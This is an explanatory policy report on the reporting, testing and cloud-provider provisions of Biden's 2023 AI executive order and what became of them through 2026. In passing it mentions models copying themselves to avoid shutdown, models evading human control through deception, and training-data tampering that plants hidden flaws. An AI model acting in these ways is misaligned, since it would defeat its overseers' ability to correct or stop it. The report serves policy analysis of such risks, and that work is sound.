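Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of very large models includes 33 that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI calls speculative. Epoch AI has since named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. That makes three models with published estimates above 10^26, and the true number is probably higher because several leading models on the list have no estimate.

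In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gave 10 models and its aggressive scenario gave 80. The projection assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing about 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the estimate of 30 may be too high, since at least one leading company made much of its progress in 2026 with smaller runs.

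Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because most companies treat training compute as a trade secret. Where a company publishes no details, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that some of Epoch AI's indirect estimates could be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and finds that almost none of the past year's leading models have even a rough estimate. Since training compute is easy for the developer to measure but very hard for anyone else, a threshold based on it depends on honest reporting or on a regulator with the power to inspect records.

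### Later laws with a compute threshold

Lawmakers have continued to use compute thresholds despite these weaknesses.

| Measure | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has additional duties |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025, withdrawn that May) | 10^26 | Export controls on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models |
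| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 10^26 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer can present evidence that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This is closer to a first filter than Biden's interim rule was, because regulators can correct errors in both directions.

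California's legislators kept Biden's threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", but they settled whether later training counts toward it, which his order had left open. A developer in California must add the computing it uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total for the original training. The state's revenue test also spares small companies the heaviest duties. Neither provision covers a capable model that stays below 10^26 operations even when its developer counts every stage. McCandlish said, for example, that a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on that threshold alone.

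## What did AI developers and cloud companies have to report?

Section 4.2 covered companies developing the largest AI models, owners of large computing clusters, and cloud providers. The Commerce Department began collecting information from model developers in January 2024. It never collected any from cloud providers, because their duties depended on a regulation that the department proposed but did not finish.

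### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, in practice this meant models above 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models. The order, as published in the Federal Register, required these companies to report to the government "on an ongoing basis", not just once when a model came out.

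Companies had to report the training they were doing or planning and how they protected it against "sophisticated threats". An intruder who tampered with the training data could give a model a flaw that later tests might not find. Companies also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them. The owner and the holder can be different, as when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud provider's servers.

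The remaining duty concerned safety. Companies had to hand over the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. The tests were to follow guidance from NIST. Until that guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could:

- make it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorists, to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
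- find flaws in software and develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws
- use software or tools to influence "real or virtual events"
- copy or spread itself

The phrase "real or virtual events" is broad and could cover a model that posts on social media, places orders through a website or operates laboratory equipment. The item on copying reflects a worry about control, since a model that could move itself to other computers would be hard to shut down.

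This interim list was narrower than the order's definition of a dangerous model, because it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covered only testing that "the company has conducted", and Section 4.2 did not require developers to run any tests. Developers also did not have to wait for an answer from the government before they trained or released a model.

### The test for computing clusters

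Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. Clusters of this size take many months to build, so the reports could have alerted the government to large training runs well before they began.

Under the interim test, a cluster was reportable if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The machines could be connected directly or through other machines.

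At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run more slowly, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent use, a realistic figure for a large training run, the same job takes about a month:

10^6 seconds ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A developer willing to train for longer could use a smaller cluster. Running at 40 percent of its capacity, a cluster capable of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the cluster threshold, would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

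The threshold was very high for 2023. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for training AI at the time, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a reportable cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would have been enough by that measure. The order did not specify which measure to use.

### What the government collected before it had a rule

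The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and surveys defense industries, issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models, according to its later Federal Register notice (2024). An organization that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own may therefore not have received it.

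The public does not know which companies answered or what they wrote. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Much of what BIS received probably concerned plans, because the bureau acknowledged in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

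### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed to replace the survey with a permanent reporting cycle, and it gave the public until October 11 to comment. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities and other nonprofit bodies were not exempt. The cycle would have worked as follows:

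1. On January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, a company would email BIS if it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months.
2. BIS would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
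4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop until it had something new to report.

Looking six months ahead would have given BIS early notice of most large projects, which companies plan well in advance, but it would have worked less well for projects they decided on quickly. If a developer decided on April 20 to train a model, started on May 1 and finished in early June, its notice would have been due on July 15 and its detailed answers no earlier than mid-August. It might already have released the model by then.

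The questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2(a), and BIS added a broad category for any other information on a model's safety and reliability, or on risks to national security. In its notice, BIS presented this category as part of the order's mandate, but section 4.2(a) does not include it.

BIS also changed some of the technical conditions.

| Condition | Order's interim test | BIS proposal |
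|---|---|---|
| Training compute, general models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Training compute, biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

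Sparsity is a technique in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise a speed that assumes it, which can be double the speed a developer gets in ordinary training. BIS excluded it to avoid counting clusters that reached the threshold only at the advertised speed. The faster network requirement would also have narrowed the rule, probably to exclude data centers built for general computing. Removing the location condition widened it, because an owner could no longer avoid reporting by dividing a cluster between two neighboring buildings.

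BIS defined training to include fine-tuning as well as the first, largest stage. But the proposal applied the threshold to a "training run" and did not make clear whether a developer had to add the stages together. A company could have read it as allowing two separate runs of 8 × 10^25 operations on the same model without reporting them.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology companies, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. This is little work for a company that can afford 100,000 chips, so objections to the rule had to be mainly about other things. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group,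 Omaar (2024) criticized the use of computing thresholds.

Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended a voluntary channel through which employees and outside parties could also report. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have depended on what each company chose to test and how candidly it answered. Reports from employees who knew of alarming results would have given BIS an independent check on those answers.

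BIS did not finalize the proposed rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024. Trump revoked the order two months later. BIS kept its survey power, which it held through an earlier delegation in Executive Order 13603 of 2012.

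### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS regularly uses it for surveys, most of which ask companies about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances, production and research.

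Republican lawmakers, industry groups and researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, objected that Congress had not meant the Defense Production Act for this purpose. The case for their view is that the Act exists to help the government make sure the country can produce what it needs for defense. In 2023 the government wanted to know whether AI models were dangerous. It had no shortage of models and was not ordering companies to make more. Checking for danger is usually the work of a safety regulator, and Congress had not created one for AI. If section 705 allows the government to require these reports, a president could demand regular safety reports from almost any industry that sells to the military.

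The order's drafters had tried to meet this objection in their choice of words. Section 4.2(a) describes its purpose as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which presents safety as a question of supply. BIS gave a fuller defense in its September 2024 notice. Manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites, radar and cybersecurity software, and the bureau expected dual-use foundation models to make these products more capable. It argued that the government therefore needed several kinds of information:

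- how many US companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so, in order to judge whether the government should stimulate their development
- how the models behaved when they met unexpected inputs, because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident
- how well companies protected the models, because an enemy might disable or manipulate them
- what dangerous abilities the models had, so that defense industries could prepare for their use by hostile states or terrorists

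BIS added that the Act links the country's ability to defend itself to the international competitiveness of its industry, and that the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

This reply is convincing for only some of the reports. Counting developers and large clusters is close to an ordinary industrial survey, and a military buyer has an obvious interest in whether a product is reliable and secure. The connection to defense is weaker for tests of whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to argue that the results might show a need for investment in defense industries, although the more direct reason for asking was to protect the public. The bureau's announcement of the proposal put much of the emphasis on safety standards and limiting misuse, which made the proposal look more like the regulation its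 critics described.

The wording of section 705 favored the government because it leaves the president wide discretion over what information is appropriate, though the Act's purpose favored the critics. No court ruled on the dispute before Trump revoked the order.

### Why the order also covered cloud providers

A foreign company or government can train a large model on a rented cluster. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) were meant to reveal such customers. Biden issued these provisions under IEEPA and the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, building on Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021.

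Trump's order concerned ordinary hacking. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records. Some rent through foreign resellers, companies that buy computing from an American provider and rent it to their own customers, sometimes without verifying those customers' identities. Trump therefore told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21, but had not proposed a rule when Biden signed his order two years later.

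Biden added a duty specific to AI. Section 4.2(c) gave the department 90 days to propose a rule requiring providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers supplied the same information about their own customers. Section 4.2(d) gave the department 180 days to propose a rule requiring providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. The resellers would have to record each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses used to manage the account.

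Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted as potentially useful for cyberattacks if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 test. Because both conditions had to hold, a foreign customer could have trained a model above 10^26 operations over three months on a cluster a third of the threshold size without the provider having to report it. An American developer would have had to report the same model.

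### The January 2024 cloud proposal

The Commerce Department answered both presidents' instructions in one document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29. Most of it concerned identity checks. Every American cloud provider would need a written "customer identification program" and would have to collect basic details from all new customers to find out which were foreign, then verify the identity of those customers.

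If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25 percent of it. Providers would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Each year they would have to certify that they had updated their programs. A provider could apply for an exemption if it had a good alternative program for preventing abuse.

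Foreign resellers would need programs that met the same standard. A provider with evidence that a reseller had no such program would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The proposal gave a provider 15 days to report a foreign customer's large training run after the transaction took place or the provider learned of it. Besides the customer's identity and payment details, the report would include:

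- the estimated number of training operations
- the expected start and end dates
- the type of AI chip
- the measures protecting the model's weights
- any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code

A provider could not escape the duty to report by deliberately avoiding the facts. The department defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and it could infer that awareness from such avoidance. One of its less obvious examples was an American company that invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud services. The company would have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a covered model.

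IEEPA set the penalties. The civil maximum was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A person who willfully broke the rules could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The department was very unsure how many businesses the proposal would affect. Its low estimate was 25 providers. Its high estimate was 1,837, which included every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services. Its estimate of the annual cost therefore ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million. The reports on AI training, which Biden had added, and the reports on resellers together made up only about 9 percent of either figure. Nearly all the rest was for identity checks.

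### Industry's objections to the cloud proposal

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, made the most detailed criticism, arguing that the proposal covered far too many services. Following Trump's order, the department defined a cloud product as a service that provides computing resources on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". Neither president's order explained that phrase, and the department read it broadly enough to include services that speed up web pages or translate website names into numerical addresses. The coalition feared that the rule might even cover blogging platforms.

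The coalition also argued that a rule about foreigners would in practice apply to Americans, because anyone on the internet might be foreign and a provider facing large fines would verify everyone to be safe. The department had proposed that providers verify only foreign customers, but it did not tell them how much checking they had to do before treating a customer as American. The coalition asked for clear "safe harbors", steps that would protect a provider from penalties if it followed them. For the AI reports, it wanted providers to be able to rely on what customers said about their own models.

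The department assumed an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. The department's checks would probably cost less than that, because it had let providers design them to suit their own risks and had dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers. But the department's estimate looks low for a corporate customer with several foreign owners.

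The coalition's best evidence came from a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security. In September 2023, the committee concluded that the identity checks in Trump's order were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might cause friction with allies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, made a similar point in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It doubted that the proposed checks would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that entered American networks with valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. It also warned that the checks could draw money and attention away from work that does detect attacks.

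These criticisms apply much less to the reporting requirement for AI training, which Biden added a month after the advisory committee finished its work. A hacker may need one cheap server for a few hours and can rent it with a stolen identity. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars, so a provider is likely to know a good deal about the customer. A foreign government could still use a front company or divide the work among several providers, but this would be harder than opening a false account.

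The coalition also questioned whether IEEPA, which concerns dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, allowed the department to regulate transactions between an American provider and an American customer. It objected, too, that the department planned to use notices in the Federal Register to decide which AI models were covered, without asking for public comment each time. The department chose this approach because it expected the technology to change quickly, but providers could have faced criminal penalties under definitions they had had no chance to dispute.

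### The cloud rules after the revocation

Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the instruction to propose reports on AI training, but left in place the instruction to propose identity checks for foreign customers, which came from his own Executive Order 13984. The White House notice extending the cyber emergency in March 2025 listed Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency and recorded that Biden's order was no longer in force. The department had still not finished the rule that month, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

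By 2026, Congress was considering its own measures, partly because of a gap in export controls. The government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips through the cloud. BIS does not treat cloud services as exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22. The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to export-controlled technology, so the agency could refuse a foreign customer as well as learn about it.

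A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated the day before that vote, is closer to Biden's approach. It would have the Commerce Department require cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, to find out whether certain foreign entities were using American data centers to train AI models. Providers would pass some of the results to the intelligence agencies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, written while the Remote Access Security Act was before the Senate, also called for mandatory identity checks and noted that the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed them.

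## What guidance on testing AI models and publishing their weights did the order commission?

Section 4.2 required AI developers to report the results of their safety tests, and Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance on how to run such tests well. NIST had to write a companion on generative AI for its AI Risk Management Framework. It also had to write one on AI for its Secure Software Development Framework, a guide to producing software with fewer security flaws. Its other tasks were to prepare guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models, start work on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and help provide testing environments. Companies did not have to follow any of this guidance.

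In April 2024, NIST released four drafts and opened a new measurement program, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*. On July 26, 270 days after the order was signed, it issued final documents on generative AI, secure development and international standards. That day it also released Dioptra, a software package for testing how AI systems stand up to deliberate attacks, and a first draft on preventing misuse of powerful models, according to the law firm Orrick's *NIST, Department of Commerce announce new guidance to help AI developers* (2024). NIST had not yet finished its report on synthetic content.

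### The risks of generative AI

NIST's companion on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What NIST meant by it |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently, often called hallucination |
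| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, or encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data, or naming the people behind anonymous data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the heavy use of computing power |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike |
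| Human-AI configuration | People relying on a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, or becoming emotionally attached to it |
| Information integrity | Easier production of misinformation and large disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, or exposure of trade secrets |
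| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked |

NIST suggested actions for each risk and sorted them by the four functions of its older framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Some are routine, such as keeping an inventory of the AI systems an organization uses. Others would matter a great deal at a leading AI company, such as setting minimum standards that a system must meet before release, planning how to halt a system whose risks prove unacceptable, and protecting whistleblowers. NIST expected organizations to choose the actions that suited them, so a hospital using a chatbot would need different ones from the company that trained the underlying model.

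NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That kept the profile useful to ordinary businesses, but none of its twelve risks covers models that can evade human control through deception, which the order included in its definition of a dual-use foundation model.

### Secure development

Reviewers can inspect the code that determines what ordinary software does, but an attacker can change an AI model without touching its code, by altering the training data. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapted NIST's existing advice to this problem. It is for companies that build models, companies that put them into products, and organizations that buy those products.

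The main additions concern data and weights. Developers should check training data for signs of tampering before they use it, store it separately from the weights, and watch both for unauthorized changes. They should provide digital signatures that buyers can use to confirm that nobody has altered the model since its release. Suggested protections for the weights include encrypting them, requiring more than one person to approve access, and keeping them on computers with no outside connection. Booth and colleagues also advised developers to consider preventing all human access to the weights.

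Developers of the largest models had to tell the government how they protected their models' weights, and officials could compare those descriptions with these practices. But the practices cover only cybersecurity during a model's development, not how a company runs the model after release. Booth and colleagues acknowledged that developers cannot fully trace how training produced a given set of weights, and asked them to record which parts of a model the practices did not cover.

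### Preventing misuse

The guidelines that came closest to the order's request for advice on red-teaming have the number AI 800-1. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and took comments until September 9, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *NIST Makes Good on Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2024). The expanded second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. The Institute, a new body within NIST, set seven objectives for a developer:

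1. **Identify possible misuse.** Before training, the developer predicts what the model will be able to do by studying similar models already in use. It then lists who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to complete to cause harm, and which of those steps the model could help with.
2. **Plan.** The developer matches each dangerous ability it expects with safeguards, and decides what it will do if they prove inadequate.
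3. **Protect the model from theft.** If safety depends on keeping the weights secret, the developer should not build the model until it can protect them well enough.
4. **Measure the risk.** The developer tests the model's abilities during and after training, and has red teams try to defeat the safeguards.
5. **Reduce the risk before release.** If the remaining risk is too high, the developer limits or delays the release.
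6. **Monitor and respond.** After release, the developer looks for misuse and pays outsiders who find flaws. It also promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith.
7. **Disclose.** The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares verified cases of misuse with other companies.

The advice on measurement is the most detailed. Developers can begin with automated tests that need few resources to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and move to more demanding tests if the results are unclear or worrying. Because a low score is reassuring only if testers tried hard to draw out the ability, the Institute advised them to improve the model's performance with better prompts, extra software or fine-tuning, as an attacker might.

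A company's red team may have a few weeks to test a model, while a hostile government has years to attack it. The Institute recommended giving testers at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. If testers still had less time or money than an attacker, the developer could make their task easier, for example by dividing it into parts or giving them more access to the model.

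The Institute warned that results on one task might not predict results on another, and that some realistic tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run. It also acknowledged that following all seven objectives could not guarantee that nobody would misuse a model.

The guidance also let each developer decide how much risk was acceptable. Two companies could follow the same steps, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about release. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop dangerous releases, though a public record of each company's reasoning would at least have let outsiders compare their decisions.

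The Institute also limited the guidelines to deliberate misuse, excluding accidental harm. They therefore did not cover a model that evaded human control by itself, and neither did the Generative AI Profile. The Institute left out smaller specialized models as well, though it acknowledged that many of them could be misused.

The draft nevertheless pleased groups with different priorities. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, praised the draft in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) as structured and pragmatic. Voluntary guidelines that leave the hardest decisions to developers are easier for both sides to accept than a rule would be.

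### Tests by the government

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute, which the order had not called for, and a consortium of outside organizations to continue the work the order had begun. Under Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its stated aims now include spreading the use of American AI and tracking competition with China, according to a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026).

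Much of CAISI's work is still testing American and foreign models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. Its agreements with leading AI companies give it access to models before and after release, and waive the companies' terms of service so that its staff can try to break the models' safeguards.

Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan its own tools and facilities for testing AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether a model's answers could create nuclear, biological or chemical threats, help nuclear weapons spread, or endanger critical infrastructure or energy supplies. They also had to work for models somewhat more capable than those already available. The department had to develop safeguards against the same threats, and it could do all of this work only to guard against them.

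The order does not explain why the Energy Department got this job, but the department's laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons. A private company cannot easily check whether its model reveals a secret about bomb design, because the company does not know the secret. The AI Safety Institute made the same point about chemical and biological weapons, saying that knowledge of them may be closely guarded and that developers may lack access to the right experts.

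The Energy Department now belongs to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The Department of Homeland Security, the military, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health also take part. The taskforce shares its findings with national security agencies. Keeping the findings secret is reasonable when the tests might reveal how to build a weapon, but it prevents outsiders from easily judging how demanding the tests are.

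### Openly published weights

Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to its model. The developer can then refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of that control. But publication lets researchers study the model closely and small companies build on it without paying to train their own.

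According to section 4.6 of the order, publishing a model's weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy and regulatory recommendations, but it did not restrict publication. The assistant secretary who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, was responsible for the work.

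The consultation had to cover the dangers of people fine-tuning published models or removing their safeguards, and the benefits for research, including AI safety research. It also had to cover voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing these dangers and benefits. The department completed its report in July 2024, and the export controls it imposed in January 2025 did not apply to published weights.

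Much of the argument over open weights depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The AI Safety Institute made this idea central to the second draft of its guidance on misuse risk and made the draft more useful to developers of open models, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. For example, a criminal gang that wants to extort money from a hospital by locking its computers must find a flaw, write a program to exploit it, get into the network, encrypt the files and collect a ransom. A new model might help with the first two steps. If free tools already do those steps equally well, publishing the model's weights adds little risk, even if its test scores are alarming.

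In 2024, this reasoning favored publishing weights in at least one area. NIST's Generative AI Profile noted recent studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine could offer. That finding applied only to the models of the time, and NIST warned that specialized biological design tools might help more.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure, but the result depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model with the best one already published, every release may seem to add little risk, even though ten such releases together add a lot. The Institute's guidelines allow this comparison because they count existing models among the alternatives an attacker could use. A regulator worried about the total risk could instead use a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without AI, but might then block models that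 add almost no risk beyond those already published.

The stronger reason for caution is that publishing a model's weights is practically irreversible. A developer can correct a mistaken risk estimate if it still controls the model, but not after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. The Institute suggested that developers first offer a model through an online service and watch how people use it, and only then consider publishing the weights. It also recommended a margin of safety, because attackers keep finding ways to improve a model after its release.

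Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train a model to make its safeguards harder to remove. These methods suit open models better than monitoring does because they change the model itself. But their effectiveness varied widely, and the Institute advised developers not to rely on any of them without evidence that it worked.

### Standards and guidance abroad

Section 11 was meant to extend this approach to other countries. The State Department had to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. NIST had to plan how the United States would promote international AI standards, which could cover terminology, data handling, and ways to check that a system is trustworthy. It published the result, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5), in July 2024.

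The State Department and the US Agency for International Development had a year to produce an "AI in Global Development Playbook" that adapted NIST's risk framework for use in other countries. They also had to prepare a global research agenda that considered AI's effects on jobs. The Department of Homeland Security had to plan how to persuade other countries to adopt American guidelines on AI in critical infrastructure. The State Department also published a profile on AI and human rights based on NIST's framework.

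NIST still works on international standards, but with a more competitive purpose. Biden's order emphasized cooperation with allies, while in its March 2026 presentation NIST listed positioning the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" among its aims. It is also writing early drafts of standards on testing AI and documenting models and data, and plans to offer them to standards organizations.

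### The documents in 2026

The Generative AI Profile is still available. In January 2025, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* described the profile as partly a response to Biden's order. By June 2026, NIST had removed that explanation but still listed the profile.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST confirms in a notice on the online edition that it is revising the framework. The instruction does not mention the profile, but at least three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias) concern the same subjects, so NIST will probably have to revise it too.

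The secure development practices have been less controversial. In May 2026, NIST still listed the document by Booth and colleagues as final.

The misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) appear to have stalled. Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, and NIST did not mention the guidelines in its March 2026 presentation. It listed newer documents in the same series: draft guidelines on automated tests (AI 800-2), and publications on statistical methods (AI 800-3) and on monitoring AI after release (AI 800-4). These should help evaluators measure a model more accurately, but they do not replace advice on when a model is too dangerous to release.

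The Trump administration has since asked AI companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It finished its own voluntary framework for testing such models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outside experts cannot comment on the framework without seeing it, whereas more than 70 commented on the first draft of the misuse guidelines.

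## How did the order address AI's role in biological and chemical weapons?

NIST's guidance on misuse left AI companies to decide how much danger was acceptable. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Biden also wanted protection that did not depend on those companies. Section 4.4 of the order commissioned two studies of how much AI adds to the danger and set up checks on the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA, which someone might need to turn a computer's design into a real organism or toxin. The Trump administration has since replaced these checks with stricter ones.

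### Two assessments of the danger

Section 4.4(a) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and how AI could help counter them. The Secretary had to consult AI laboratories, independent evaluators and the Energy Department, which was planning its own tests of AI models. The Secretary then had to report to the president on which types of model posed a risk and recommend ways to regulate or oversee them. Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office delivered the report in April 2024 and published it in June.

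The office's main finding was that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for malicious people to learn about chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors". Her office thought that gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules made the problem worse, which could lead to dangerous accidents as well as attacks.

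According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), the office also acknowledged that some chemical and biological models failed often or produced false results, although it expected them to improve. An attacker would still need a laboratory, so the office wanted closer oversight of automated "cloud labs", which customers operate remotely.

Its other recommendations included identity checks on customers of high-risk tools, guidance on releasing the weights of biological models, and standard tests of language models with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. None was binding. Callahan said the leading AI companies wanted to do a good job on these threats but were "not quite sure exactly how", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

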